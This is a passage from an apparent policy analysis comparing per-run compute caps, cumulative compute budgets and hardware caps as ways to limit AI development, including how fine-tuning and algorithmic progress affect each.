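A per-run cap doesn't limit experiments, which produce the methods that make the cap obsolete. A cumulative budget would cover experiments too, but it would have to be very tight to make much difference, because the discoveries on Barnett's list needed so little compute. A separate limit on research compute, like Calero's, seems better suited, because developers couldn't then use a large allowance for serving users to do research instead.

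A per-run cap works poorly for small additions to a model, such as fine-tuning, which according to Ansari typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for the original training. A regulator might miss or exempt fine-tuning, while a cumulative budget would count it automatically. But the amount counted would be too small to discourage anyone. Fine-tuning a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would take at most 10²⁴ FLOP, so a firm could do it 5,000 times before using up its lifetime budget.

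Hardware caps have a different weakness, which Barnett points out in his 2025 study of past discoveries: researchers with a limited number of chips could run them for longer. His example of a cap would let each group have five H100s or 16 of an older chip, the A100, but would not limit how many years they used them. A cumulative budget would limit that use, as long as someone metered even very small clusters. Unlike a budget, though, a hardware cap prevents sudden bursts of computing and limits how many AI systems can run at once.

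Any of these limits may reduce a firm's capability less than the cut in compute suggests. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) models two developers who both start with $1,000 for training. Both benefit from better algorithms and cheaper hardware, but one's budget stays at $1,000 while the other's compute grows by an additional factor of 3.6 every year. The gap in their models' loss first widens and then shrinks, because extra compute reduces loss less and less.

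If loss is a good guide to what matters, a firm under a fixed cap would eventually come close to a firm with no cap. But on the logarithmic scale used for the hypothetical firm, the gap would keep growing by about 0.56 points a year. The choice of measure therefore affects how long a cap can delay progress. It matters less for a firm that has used up its budget, because that firm can't train at all and so can't use better algorithms to catch up.
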